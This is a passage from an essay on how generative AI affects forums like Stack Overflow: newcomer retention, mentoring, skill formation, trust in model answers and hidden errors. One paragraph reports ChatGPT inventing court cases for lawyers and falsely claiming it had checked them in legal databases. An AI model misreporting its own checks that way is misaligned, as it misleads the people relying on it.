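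*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) gives another reason not to publish everything automatically. In its formal model of an archive written by both people and AI, the archive grows healthily when people write most of it and learn mainly from the archive. In another scenario, AI contributes at ten times the human rate, and relying on AI too heavily remains a risk even when its text is nearly as good as possible. A site that accepted AI solutions could ask each user to state which software version they had tested and whether the fix worked, information the AI usually doesn't have.

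## How newcomers join when basic questions go to a model

Every forum needs newcomers to replace the volunteers it loses. *Situated Learning* (1991), by the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger, is the best-known account of how newcomers become full members of a group. One of its examples is apprentice tailors in Liberia, who began with finishing work, such as hems and buttons, on garments others had made. The last step they learned was cutting the cloth, where a mistake could ruin it.

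Lave and Wenger used the term "legitimate peripheral participation" for the way newcomers learn a community's practice by starting with small, low-risk contributions at its edge. The participation is legitimate when existing members accept that the newcomer belongs there.

On a forum, a basic question can be that kind of contribution. By posting about the repeating random numbers, the beginner learns what a good question looks like and who on the site knows about the subject. A few months later, the beginner may recognise the same fault in someone else's program and answer. SmarterArticles describes a similar loop, and argues that it never starts if the beginner asks a chatbot instead. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

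1. Experts start out as beginners who post questions.
2. Posting teaches them how the community works and connects them with its members.
3. A model removes their reason to post.
4. So fewer beginners become experts.

"Experts" can mean people who know the subject or people who answer on the forum. A beginner who learns everything from a model could become an excellent programmer but never answer anyone's questions, leaving the forum short of a volunteer. Claims about whether newcomers join a community therefore need separate evidence from claims about whether they learn its subject.

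### How many experts began by asking

Kim and colleagues found far more frequent answerers than frequent askers on Stack Overflow, and few of the askers took up answering after ChatGPT's release. This doesn't fit well with SmarterArticles' claim that most experts on Stack Exchange began with a basic question. But the study classified people by a single year's posts, so some veteran answerers may have asked their basic questions long before that year.

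Newcomers could always join without asking questions. A competent programmer, for example, could start by combining incomplete answers, as Spolsky advised. Losing basic questions should therefore matter less to a site whose volunteers arrive skilled than to one that trains them.

There is better evidence that models remove the reason to post. Quinn and Gutt, in *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) on Knowledge Seeking*, found that ChatGPT's arrival reduced questions on Stack Exchange mainly among casual users, with a drop of about 18.2%. Highly committed members contributed much less to the fall. Some casual users have had accounts for years and ask something occasionally, but most newcomers presumably start out as casual users.

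People who already belong to a community seem to save certain kinds of questions for it. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11 current users of such communities. They increasingly relied on AI for convenience but still asked people when a question was complex, ambiguous or a matter of trust.

These users already knew how to ask a community for help. A beginner who takes every simple question to a model may not post until a problem is hard and probably urgent, and would then have to learn the site's customs while trying to get help with it. This would be like the Liberian tailors' apprentices starting with cutting cloth, which they normally learn after sewing.

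### Newcomers on seven Stack Exchange sites

In *Generative AI and interrupted peripheral participation* (August 2026), Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University followed seven Stack Exchange sites from 2016 to 2025 to test whether newcomers stay. According to SmarterArticles, they grouped the sites by how easily a machine could produce the knowledge and how easily a user could check it. They used difference-in-differences to compare the groups before and after ChatGPT's release.

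| Sites | Newcomers active a year later, before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence, Data Science | 11.5% | 6.0% | 5.5 | 47% |
| Statistics, Physics, Chemistry | 12.7% | 9.7% | 3.0 | 24% |
| Cooking, Travel | 6.9% | 5.1% | 1.8 | 26% |

In Du and colleagues' data, two code-heavy sites did much worse than the other five. The paper describes a gradient, with larger falls where a machine can more easily produce the knowledge, but this appears only in percentage points. In relative terms, the science sites lost no more than the cooking and travel sites.

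The cooking and travel sites show roughly what would have happened without much help from AI. Subtracting their fall from the 5.5-point fall on the code-heavy sites leaves 3.7 points. Even that may overstate the effect of people asking a model instead, because one of the two code-heavy sites is about artificial intelligence, and ChatGPT's release probably brought it curious visitors who asked one question and had no reason to return.

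Retention reflects both how often people need a site and how attached they are to it. Suppose a newcomer has six questions during the period in which the researchers check for activity, and a model settles each one with 90% probability. The chance that at least one still reaches the site is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Retention would fall by about half even if newcomers liked the site as much as before. They would still meet its members less often, as the argument about peripheral participation predicts, but making the site friendlier wouldn't bring them back.

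Among regulars on the code-heavy sites (people with at least ten recorded interactions), the share still active a year later went from 57.7% to 54.1%, which Du and colleagues don't treat as a real change. Among people with only one or two interactions, it fell from 9.5% to 6.2%. Regulars' retention rose on the cooking and travel sites.

A site can lose most of its regulars even if each one is about as likely to stay as before. Suppose a code-heavy site has 100 regulars and 57.7% of them remain after a year. It needs about 42 new regulars a year to replace the others. If newcomers keep arriving at the same rate but only 6.0% of them stay instead of 11.5%, the site gains about 22 new regulars a year. With 54.1% of regulars remaining each year, their number eventually settles at

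22 / (1 − 0.541) ≈ 48

If only half as many newcomers arrive, it settles at about 24.

The number of newcomers probably fell. First-time posters made up a smaller share of askers in all three groups of sites, and the drop was about the same in each. Du and colleagues conclude that AI "shapes who returns more than who first arrives". But activity on the code-heavy sites fell by around 80% from its 2020 peak, so a smaller share of the remaining askers means far fewer newcomers. Some of that decline came before ChatGPT, which was released two years after the peak.

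### Structural closure

Du and colleagues also mapped who answered whom. Sociologists call the dense ties within a close group "bonding" and the thinner ties between groups "bridging". Du and colleagues use "structural closure" for a community whose bridging ties weaken while the ties among regulars persist. A newcomer to such a site would find it harder to get to know people outside one group.

They used several measures of this on the code-heavy sites:

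- Modularity is higher when a network splits more cleanly into separate clusters. It rose by 0.085 in the main estimate and by 0.158 when the researchers compared the sites with a weighted mix of others.
- Average path length is the number of steps it typically takes to get from one user to another. It also rose.
- The E-I index is the number of ties between groups minus the number within groups, divided by all ties. It swung sharply towards ties within groups.

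Difference-in-differences requires the groups of sites to have been moving in parallel before ChatGPT's release, and on the E-I index they weren't. The later swing could be a continuation of an earlier trend, so Du and colleagues don't treat it as evidence of cause.

The other two measures may partly reflect the sites' shrinking. A network with few ties tends to break into separate clusters whatever its members do, and in one of the study's diagrams the connected core of the Data Science site shrinks from 70 users in 2019 to four in 2024. The cooking and travel sites, which SmarterArticles considers the best evidence against this explanation, kept their structure but lost only about 40% of their activity, while the code-heavy sites lost about 80%. A fairer test would be to randomly remove 80% of the activity from the earlier networks and measure how much modularity rises.

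A few very active users don't seem to have absorbed the remaining activity. That would have raised inequality in how connected people were, but on the code-heavy sites this inequality fell. Newcomers who post have fewer people to meet, and they also wait longer for a reply. The median wait for a first answer grew by two to five hours in all three groups.

### Help for beginners whom forums put off

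Even before ChatGPT, nearly nine in ten newcomers to the code-heavy sites were inactive a year later. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* describes Stack Overflow's low retention as a constant problem that ChatGPT made worse. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East notes that many newcomers had long found the site dismissive, while an AI assistant replies immediately and conversationally.

A beginner who got a sarcastic comment and had their question closed was taking part at the edge of the community, but its members hadn't accepted that the beginner belonged. Posting may have mainly taught that person to stay away. The argument about peripheral participation depends on newcomers being welcomed. Many never were, and they lose little by asking a model.

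A model can also help a beginner write a first post. It could supply the missing search term, "seed", cut a long program down to the few lines that show the fault, and ask for the details that a regular would otherwise request in a comment. In 2024, Stack Overflow introduced the Staging Ground, where experienced members give similar help by commenting on a newcomer's question before it becomes public. This takes volunteers' time, but the beginner gets to know a member of the site, which doesn't happen with a model.

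Better first posts could offset some of the loss if enough people still have a reason to write one. On the code-heavy sites, newcomer retention fell by nearly half despite any improvement in first posts.

### First contributions to open-source projects

Models have made it easier for newcomers to take part in open-source software, at least on the surface. Google Summer of Code pays newcomers a stipend and pairs them with mentors in open-source projects. Some later return as mentors themselves. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (Xing, Feng and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 threads about AI from the programme's private mailing list for mentors, and on interviews with 15 mentors and administrators.

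Projects used to give applicants small starter tasks, and the results showed mentors what each person could do. Applicants can now have a model complete those tasks. One mentor received proposals that still contained the chatbot's line "here is the proposal you asked for". Another chose an applicant whose proposal looked right, then found that the person couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking code changes. A third asked contributors why they had made a change, and the explanation was AI-generated too.

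Here the beginner still makes the small contribution, but mentors can no longer tell from it what to teach. Mentors also spend more time checking, and one organisation left the programme because it couldn't handle the extra work. One mentor recalled debugging alongside a contributor as "serious mental effort" that had helped both of them grow. Mentors and contributors lose that benefit if a model finds the bug.

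Some mentors saw benefits. One thought AI helped newcomers ask more nuanced questions, and another liked that contributors could get feedback on their code without waiting for a person. A third used AI to prepare introductory material and answer newcomers' questions quickly.

Some projects have responded by selecting people with months of visible contributions, because a proposal alone proves little. This is sensible, but it favours applicants who can work unpaid for months. Others ask newcomers to explain their code. When code looks AI-generated, one mentor asks what led the newcomer to that solution and how they tested it. Xing and colleagues prefer rules that require newcomers to understand their code over rules about who wrote it, because mentors can rarely prove that a model wrote something. Asking for an explanation also teaches the newcomer while the mentor checks the work.

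All of this evidence comes from mentors, as Xing and colleagues didn't interview the newcomers. People are also more likely to write to a mailing list about a bad applicant than a good one. The study is convincing about the extra checking, which mentors do themselves, but less so about how much newcomers learn.

### Does asking a model impair learning?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) directly tested how using an AI assistant affects learning. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half could ask a GPT-4o-based assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution. The other half had only the instructions and examples. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

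The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (p = 0.010). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and learned from having to fix them alone.

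Results within the AI group varied enormously. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
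| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The scores in the table average about 51%, which implies that the group without AI averaged roughly 66%. People who asked only about concepts therefore did about as well as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with. Each row includes only two to seven people, so one unusual person could change an average considerably.

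Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs Tamkin, describes the participants as mostly junior engineers. Though new to Trio, more than half had been coding for seven years or more. True beginners might do worse because they know less about what to ask, or they might gain more from a patient explanation. The programmer Sean Goedecke objects to people treating the paper as proof that AI makes users "slower and dumber" (Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*). The paper doesn't support either claim in general, since it found no significant difference in speed and tested one library for about half an hour.

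A bigger limitation for forums is that nobody in Shen and Tamkin's experiment asked another person for help. It compared people who had a model with people who worked alone. A programmer who copies a finished answer from Stack Overflow also skips the errors that someone working alone would run into. To find out whether people learn less from a model than from a forum, an experiment would need a third group that posts questions and waits for experts to reply.

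People may learn partly because they have to wait for an answer. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without help, then with AI available on request, then without help again. They asked more often when there was less to deter them, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. Weaker solvers may have asked more, so this doesn't prove that asking caused the poor results. Someone posting a question on a forum has to write it carefully, risk looking foolish and wait, which is a good reason to spend another ten minutes on the problem first. Newcomers who can ask a model instead no longer have that reason to keep trying.

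Results over longer periods are also mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, stronger signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower improvement. This association did not appear among users linked to teams for two major contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. The study suggests that contests without AI select people who use AI to supplement practice rather than replace it.

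In experiments, AI often improves people's performance while they have it but leaves their unaided skill unchanged or worse, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). The paper also cautions that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Companies can see how millions of people use AI but not what those people could do without it, while experiments measure unaided skill but only in small groups.

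### Questions that used to go to colleagues

Workplaces are a useful comparison because newcomers there meet their colleagues even if they never ask them a question. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). Many questions that employees used to ask each other now went to Claude first. One employee disliked that "have you asked Claude?" was a common response, a workplace example of the AI-first norm.

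A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but added that they "learn faster" and get better answers. This is one person's impression, but it illustrates the difference between learning and joining, since the juniors may have gained knowledge while losing contact with the people who used to teach them.

One employee in the study sends 80–90% of questions to Claude but also asks "way more questions" than before, so that share doesn't necessarily mean colleagues get fewer. If 85% go to Claude, a nearly sevenfold increase in the total would leave colleagues with as many as before. About half of those interviewed said that collaboration in their team hadn't changed. Others reported less contact, including one who depended on the team 80% less but found the remaining 20% crucial. The staff weren't answering anonymously and were discussing their employer's product,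 so they may have overstated the benefits.

Fortune (2026) reports that engineers at Anthropic used to pair program, with two people working on the same code, to get through hard problems. By June 2026, they were increasingly doing so to see how their colleagues used AI tools. A new engineer could still learn by watching.

Larger studies don't find that office workers stop talking to each other. Rizzo (2026), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Collaboration and Social Networks*, followed more than 12,000 office workers for 13 months while their organisation gradually introduced Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. People who used it spent more time collaborating and interacted with more colleagues, and their networks became less clustered. Du and colleagues found the opposite on the code-heavy sites.

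One reason may be that office workers share projects and meetings, so they still have occasions to talk when a model answers their questions. Someone also needs to check and approve an AI-assisted draft. On Stack Overflow, by contrast, strangers usually interact only because one of them has asked a question.

Newcomers may still lose out in offices. Rizzo found that Copilot users concentrated more of their collaboration on colleagues they already had a strong history with, and a new employee has no such history. Rizzo's results are averages for the whole workforce, so they could hide a loss for new staff.

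In *New employee Copilot usage*, Vorvoreanu, Graham and colleagues (2025) studied 125 newcomers, all interns at Microsoft. More frequent Copilot users felt better integrated at work. Copilot may have helped them settle in, or confident interns who already felt at home may have made more use of every resource, including Copilot.

Other data suggest that the balance shifts towards working alone even when people communicate more. Counts (2026), in *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace*, used records from Microsoft's office software at several large companies. Among people who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks, actions such as writing documents rose by 21.2% and communication rose by 7.1%. The communication total includes reading and sorting email, which declined, so it is weak evidence of whether anyone was mentoring a junior colleague.

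In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 office workers to imagine doing a task with or without AI and then rate how likely they were to ask a colleague for help. On a five-point scale, the rating was 0.24 points lower with AI. It fell most for brainstorming, by 0.41 points, and by only 0.12 points for looking up facts, the task closest to a typical forum question. The smaller drop could be due to chance. Even without AI, people were least inclined to ask a colleague for facts. The ratings measure what people expect to do, which may differ from what they actually do.

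When participants imagined using AI in a workspace that colleagues could see, their rating was about 0.31 points higher than when they imagined using it privately. Some said that colleagues in the shared workspace would already know the background and could see that they had tried. One wrote that asking after private AI use "felt more vulnerable and like more of an imposition". A forum newcomer who has spent an hour with a model is in the same position as the private users, because nobody on the site saw the conversation. Describing it in the question would at least show regulars that the newcomer tried first, and where the model's explanation stopped making sense.

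## When relying on a model's answer is reasonable

Suppose the beginner with the repeating random numbers asks a model and gets the explanation that the generators all took their seed from the same clock reading. The beginner has never studied random-number generators and couldn't tell this explanation from a false one in the same style. Believing it is a case of epistemic dependence, which means believing something on the word of a source whose reasons one cannot check.

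### Believing an expert one cannot check

People depended on others in this way long before language models existed. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without evidence of his own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to do it for all of them.

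In his analysis, a layperson B has good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe a claim p. B's reasons concern A's training and research, so they add nothing to the case for p itself. If B relies on A, who relies on someone else, the chain has to end with a person who has the evidence.

Hardwig argues that intelligent laypeople who read up on a subject and decide independently, as many would advise, often end up with worse beliefs. They may lack the time, training or talent to repeat the expert's work, and may be unable to judge the evidence even after seeing it. A layperson can raise a good objection, but only someone with the expert's knowledge can tell that it is good. Hardwig thinks that even a patient whose doctors disagree should not read a little and then make their own diagnosis.

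Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig describes a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in it. But he allows that a layperson can reasonably refuse to believe an expert who is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues.

People can rely on a source without trusting it. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, compares a friend who carelessly lets someone's tulips die with an automatic sprinkler that fails to come on. The owner may feel betrayed by the friend but only disappointed by the sprinkler. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, describes a careless tax adviser whose boss audits his work. The client has good reason to rely on the adviser's figures without trusting him.

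Deference means letting a source's judgement override one's own, so a beginner with no opinion about seeds isn't deferring to anyone. The beginner could also use the model just as a tool, by running the corrected program and seeing different numbers, without believing any explanation.

Hardwig's argument works only if someone in the chain has good reasons, and it isn't obvious that a model has any. Hila (2025) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that models reliably pass on information that people justified earlier, but don't understand the justification. The chain would then end with the programmers who worked out the clock problem years ago. This account fits the random-number answer but not the new theorems that models now prove, because nobody already had reasons to believe those. A mathematician can still have good reasons to believe such a theorem if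 a computer has checked the proof.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training preserves the general patterns of expert writing better than it preserves who made a claim, where it came from and what counted against it. A beginner who asks the model might therefore never see a comment such as "this is wrong since version 3".

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Hardwig later described a layperson's reliance on experts as at least partly blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objects that novices can often find evidence about which expert to believe, even if they can't judge the subject itself, and he discusses five kinds of such evidence.

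| Evidence about the source | In a forum thread | With a model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Rival answers, and comments that criticise them | One explanation, usually with no opponent |
| Agreement of other experts | Votes and confirming comments | Other models, or the same model asked again |
| Credentials | Reputation points, badges, sometimes a real name | Test scores for the model as a whole |
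| Interests and biases | Vary between answerers | The same company behind every answer |
| Track record | The answerer's old posts | Whatever the asker has tried before |

A novice usually can't judge an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks the novice has some reason to believe an expert who rebuts every point another expert makes and gets no rebuttal in return. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can produce those too. Such replies from a model give almost no reason to believe it. Magnus (2025) points out in *On trusting chatbots* that people who learn to write like experts usually learn something about the subject too, whereas models can write in an expert's style whether or not the content is true.

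A model's argument is more useful when a novice can check part of it. For example, if the explanation is that the random number generators share a seed, the novice can print the seeds and compare them.

Goldman warns against counting the experts on each side. A guru's followers all agree with the guru, but their agreement is no extra evidence that the guru is right. He shows why with Bayes' rule. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y mean that two sources believe it. The weight of their agreement is

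P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The last bracket measures what Y adds. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when H is false as when H is true, the bracket equals 1 and Y adds nothing. Suppose each source endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A novice who starts at even odds should be 80% confident in H after X endorses it, and about 94% confident after an independent Y endorses it too. If Y only repeats X, the novice should stay at 80%.

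In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects Goldman's general principle that non-independent agreement adds nothing, arguing that its formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. But Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea. Whoever is right, a vote from someone who ran the code should count for more than one from someone who liked the explanation, and Stack Overflow's vote totals don't separate the two. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. That is too strong if the models make different mistakes, though their mistakes often overlap.

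A novice can judge a model partly by its test scores, because a model that scores well on programming tests is more likely to be right about a program. Magnus objects that no single reliability figure makes sense for a chatbot, since accuracy varies with the topic and the wording of the question, and companies keep changing their models. A medical degree has some of the same problems. It is weak evidence that a doctor knows about a particular rare disease, yet patients sensibly prefer doctors with medical degrees.

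Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of non-profit organisations' studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of drug companies' studies. A model earns no reputation points, but the company behind it wants satisfied users, and people who rate answers during training tend to prefer ones that sound assertive or match what they already believe. Someone answering on a forum may be just as biased, for example towards a favourite programming library, but the next person to answer may prefer a different one.

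### What a track record shows

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. An ordinary person today can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can likewise see that a repair worked. If a source keeps getting such things right when there were many ways to be wrong, luck is an unlikely explanation.

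This evidence is available for models too, and programmers can collect it more easily than most people because they can run a model's code within seconds. A member of a gardening forum may have to wait a season to find out whether advice was good, and someone who asks how to word a will may never find out. Programmers' experience with models is therefore a poor guide to how much members of those communities should rely on them.

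Good answers on one topic can also mislead users about how reliable a model is on a related one. Magnus asked ChatGPT 3.5 about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and the answers could be pretty good. Its answers about the related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label used in only a handful of papers, were often terrible. One answer listed Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis among the three people the thesis is named after.

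Magnus argues that if a human source became unreliable exactly where the checker's knowledge ended, it would be a coincidence. With a model it may not be, because the common topics that beginners can check are also the ones with the most training text, and beginners need help with the rarer ones. Current models are much better than ChatGPT 3.5, but a beginner's spot checks still mostly cover the easier topics.

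*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that novices can reliably reach a better-justified view by assessing experts. This seems too pessimistic for programming, where a novice can often test an answer by seeing whether the program works, but more plausible for questions whose answers nobody can test soon.

### Is a model's answer testimony?

A person who says that it is raining takes responsibility for that being true, so the listener has more to rely on than the words themselves. Philosophers disagree about whether a model's answer can be testimony in this sense.

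Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and that others must be able to sanction it when those descriptions are wrong. Models fine-tuned for correctness may meet the first requirement, but they fail the second. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to respect. A cooperative speaker cares about getting things right for the listener, who then owes the speaker respect. Almotahari thinks nobody owes a model this kind of respect, so models aren't cooperative speakers and can't make assertions. A reader who thinks models may have moral standing would reject the claim that nobody owes them this respect.

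The best reply is Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller's example of an airport announcement, which Almotahari quotes. Travellers learn the same thing in the same way whether an employee or a computer produces the words. If the computer is reliable, it is hard to see what a responsible speaker would add. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) makes the related point that people who complain that models "hallucinate" already assume that models present some of their outputs as facts.

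Almotahari can accept that travellers learn from loudspeaker announcements. He suggests that models might pass on knowledge as reliable clocks do, without giving anyone their word. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, reports a similar concession by the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker. Fricker calls recorded announcements "fake testimony" but thinks a listener who discovers that an announcement is recorded still has good grounds for believing it.

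Freiman proposes a new category, "AI-testimony". An output counts as AI-testimony if it states something that can be true or false, no other person was directly involved in producing and delivering it, and it seems to the listener like something a human would say. The definition doesn't require the output to be reliable, so calling an answer AI-testimony doesn't show that anyone should believe it.

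The airport example is also less favourable to models than it seems. Airport staff are responsible for each announcement, and if they send passengers to the wrong gate, they soon hear about it. No employee of an AI company reads the answer a model gives a beginner. An answerer on Stack Overflow, even an anonymous one, can lose points for a mistake, and readers can ask for an explanation. Responsibility therefore matters partly because it makes errors less likely and easier to correct. A model could in principle be accurate enough to make up for the lack of responsibility, but the asker would need evidence of that accuracy.

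Pritchard argues that high accuracy isn't enough to justify trust. He requires the good outcome to be "safe", meaning that it could not easily have failed to happen. A parachute that opened 99% of the time but came close to failing at every jump would not be safe in this sense, and nobody should trust it. He thinks generative AI fails the same test. His objection is somewhat persuasive when a small change in the wording of a question would have produced a different answer.

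But the asker can often make the outcome safer. A beginner who tests the program on many inputs no longer depends on having worded the question well, much as the tax adviser's client relies on the audit. Rephrasing the question and comparing the answers is a weaker check because a model can make the same mistake every time. If Pritchard's standard rules out every source that could easily have been wrong, it also rules out many forum answers from strangers.

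The dispute over testimony helps explain some forum rules. Butlin and Viebahn note that people can use AI to generate assertions on their own behalf. A member who checks a model's answer and posts it under their own name is responsible for it in a way the model isn't. LessWrong wanted roughly this when it required established members to vouch for what they posted.

### What developers say about trust

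Developers have been using AI more while saying they trust it less. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that only 29% of the more than 49,000 developers surveyed trusted the accuracy of AI tools, down from 40%. In the same survey, 66% said they were spending more time fixing AI-generated code that was "almost right". Such code can pass the first test and fail weeks later, which is a problem for anyone who judges a model by whether its fixes work.

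The survey also found that 75% of respondents would still ask another person when they didn't trust the AI's answer. That person could be a colleague rather than someone on a forum, and the figure applies only to answers they distrusted.

Part of the fall in trust probably comes from a neutral option that Stack Overflow added to the question in 2025. Among people learning to code, the share with some trust in AI's accuracy fell from 44.9% to 31.3%, but the share with high trust rose from 4.2% to 6.1%, as one would expect if lukewarm respondents had moved to the neutral option. But that option can't explain why the share of learners with an unfavourable view of AI tools rose from 6.4% to 26.3%, so some of the disillusionment looks real.

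Use of AI tools can rise while trust in them falls, because as the tools spread, more of their users are people who were reluctant to begin with. In 2025, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. Experience may have reassured the daily users, or people who already trusted AI may have chosen to use it more.

A smaller survey of almost 900 people in February 2026 found that 58% used AI at work every day, up from 47% in 2025. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* reports that 38% named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI. Distrust was most common among experienced developers. When learning something, 29% of them turned to AI first, compared with 36% of early-career developers, so the people least able to spot a wrong answer were somewhat more likely to start with a model. Only 1% used AI alone, but those who also used documentation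 may not have checked each answer against it.

Goldman's advice about interests applies to these surveys too. Stack Overflow presents itself as a source of "human-verified knowledge", so distrust of AI is good for its business. It designed the 2026 survey with OpenAI, which benefits when people trust AI. Respondents are also unusually attached to the site, and 84% of those asked about community platforms in 2025 used it. The surveys probably miss people who have left the site, as well as nearly all members of non-technical communities.

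### Too much reliance and too little

Falling trust could be good or bad. Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. If a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, falling trust helps when it leads people to reject more of the 20 and hurts when it leads them to reject more of the 80.

| Reader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
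|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 |
| Accepts four in five at random | 64 | 16 |
| Expert who can usually tell | 76 | 4 |
| Rejects half of everything after a warning | 40 | 10 |

The expert and the random reader both accept 80 answers, so they might report the same level of trust in a survey. An experimenter has to know which answers are wrong to tell them apart. Compared with accepting everything, the warning prevents 10 mistakes but also leads the reader to reject 40 correct answers.

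A model's stated confidence helps readers judge an answer only if the model expresses more doubt when it is wrong. In that case, it is more useful than a general warning that the model can make mistakes. Cited sources help only if they exist and the reader opens them.

Expertise doesn't help either if the expert doesn't use it. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Magnus recounts that one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real instead of looking them up, which the lawyer was trained to do. ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting.

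### The same wrong answer for a beginner and an expert

Suppose a beginner and an expert each ask a model how to stop a website's password-reset codes from repeating. Both get the same answer, which is to create one random-number generator and reuse it. That would be right for a dice game but is wrong for reset codes, because an attacker may be able to work out an ordinary generator's state and predict the next code. The website needs a generator designed for security.

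The beginner might do everything Goldman suggests and still believe the answer. The explanation about the clock is true, and the codes stop repeating. A second model may give the same answer, and people in old forum threads about repeating numbers recommend the same fix. The belief is reasonable by Hardwig's standard, since he grants that a layperson can have good reasons to believe something false. But the beginner tested whether the codes repeat, not whether anyone could predict them.

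The expert sees the mistake immediately, keeps the correct explanation of the clock and replaces the generator. An expert who accepted the answer without thinking would have less excuse than the beginner, because the expert didn't need to depend on anyone.

On a forum, a reader might warn the beginner not to use an ordinary generator for passwords. The beginner couldn't have asked for this warning without already knowing that predictability mattered. But forum members could give it only if the question mentioned passwords. If the beginner asked only why some random numbers were repeating, people would probably recommend using a single generator, as the model did.

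The beginner doesn't need to know any cryptography to see that strangers would gain from breaking into accounts and that a break-in might go unnoticed for months. A test that takes seconds can't rule out such a break-in, so the beginner should at least ask the model how the codes could fail, and preferably ask someone who works in security before the site goes live.

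## How errors spread when everyone asks a model first

An undetected error is a wrong answer that the asker accepts, so no question about it reaches the forum. For example, a beginner who uses a model's fix to stop password-reset codes from repeating has no reason to post a question once the repeats stop, although an attacker may be able to predict the next code. A model can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people separately, and someone who spots the mistake can't warn the others as they could on a public page.

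### Errors that never reach the forum

Suppose a forum's members ask a model 1,000 questions and it gets 100 of them wrong. (All the numbers here are invented.) The askers notice half of the wrong answers and post those 50 questions. They are also dissatisfied with 10% of the 900 right answers, perhaps because they can't follow the explanation, so they post those 90 questions too. The forum receives 140 questions, and the model had answered 36% of them wrong. The askers don't notice the other 50 wrong answers, so they don't post those questions.

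The model is wrong 10% of the time. Answerers who judge it by the questions they see might think it is wrong 36% of the time, while askers, who noticed 50 mistakes in 1,000 answers, might say 5%. This could be one reason experts and beginners disagree about how good models are.

If e is the model's error rate, d the share of errors that askers notice and u the share of right answers that they post about anyway, then

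share of posted questions with a wrong answer behind them = ed / (ed + (1 − e)u)

undetected errors per question asked = e(1 − d)

The first number can fall while the second stays high. The table, whose figures are also invented, compares the original case with a better model whose remaining mistakes are harder to spot, and with a subject such as gardening, where people can't easily test advice.

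| | Original case | Better model, subtler mistakes | Advice that is hard to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Share of errors that askers notice | 50% | 25% | 20% |
| Wrong answers that lead to a post | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Right answers that lead to a post | 90 | 96 | 90 |
| Share of posts with a wrong answer behind them | 36% | 9% | 18% |
| Errors that stay private | 50 | 30 | 80 |

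With the better model, 80% fewer wrong answers reach the forum, but private errors fall by only 40%. The gardeners have the most private errors, yet their experts see fewer of the model's mistakes than the programmers' experts do in the original case. The number of mistakes seen on a forum is therefore a poor guide to how much a model harms the forum's members.

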